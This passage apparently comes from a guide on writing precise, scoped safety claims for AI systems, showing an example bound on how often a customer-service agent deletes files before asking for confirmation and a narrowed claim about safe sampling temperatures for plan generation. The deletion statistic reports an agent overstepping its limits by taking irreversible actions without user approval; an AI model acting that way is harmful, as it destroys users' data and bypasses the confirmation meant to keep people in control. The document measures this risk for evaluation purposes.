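> We tested version 2.3 of the agent with fixed weights and a fixed system prompt, sampling from all tokens at temperature 0.7. For requests drawn at random from customer traffic in March, the average probability that the agent deletes a file before asking for confirmation is between 0.011 and 0.045, with no limit on the number of clarifications. We searched the tool log to determine whether a deletion took place. We calculated the bounds at a 95% confidence level from 400 logged decisions, assuming that the agent behaves the same after a clarification as before.

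A reader can check each part against their own use. The bounds may not apply to a company that runs the agent at temperature 1 or serves different customers. A company that expects 100,000 similar requests should plan for 1,100 to 4,500 deletions. Because the bounds describe an average, some users may face a higher risk.

The same form can correct a claim that is too broad. Spieker and colleagues concluded from their study of manufacturing plans that temperatures up to 1 are the certified safe range. For one of their models, the evidence supports this statement:

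> When the model trained on 30% of the data samples from all tokens at temperature 1, between 97.1% and 100% of the test inputs have a probability of at least 0.90 of producing a correctly ordered plan of at most 20 tokens. A program checks the order of the operations. The bounds need no confidence level because the tool read the token probabilities directly and checked every test input.

"Safe" now means that the plan follows a rule about the order of operations, so nobody can mistake the result for a guarantee that the plan suits the part. The new version also contains no claim about higher temperatures.
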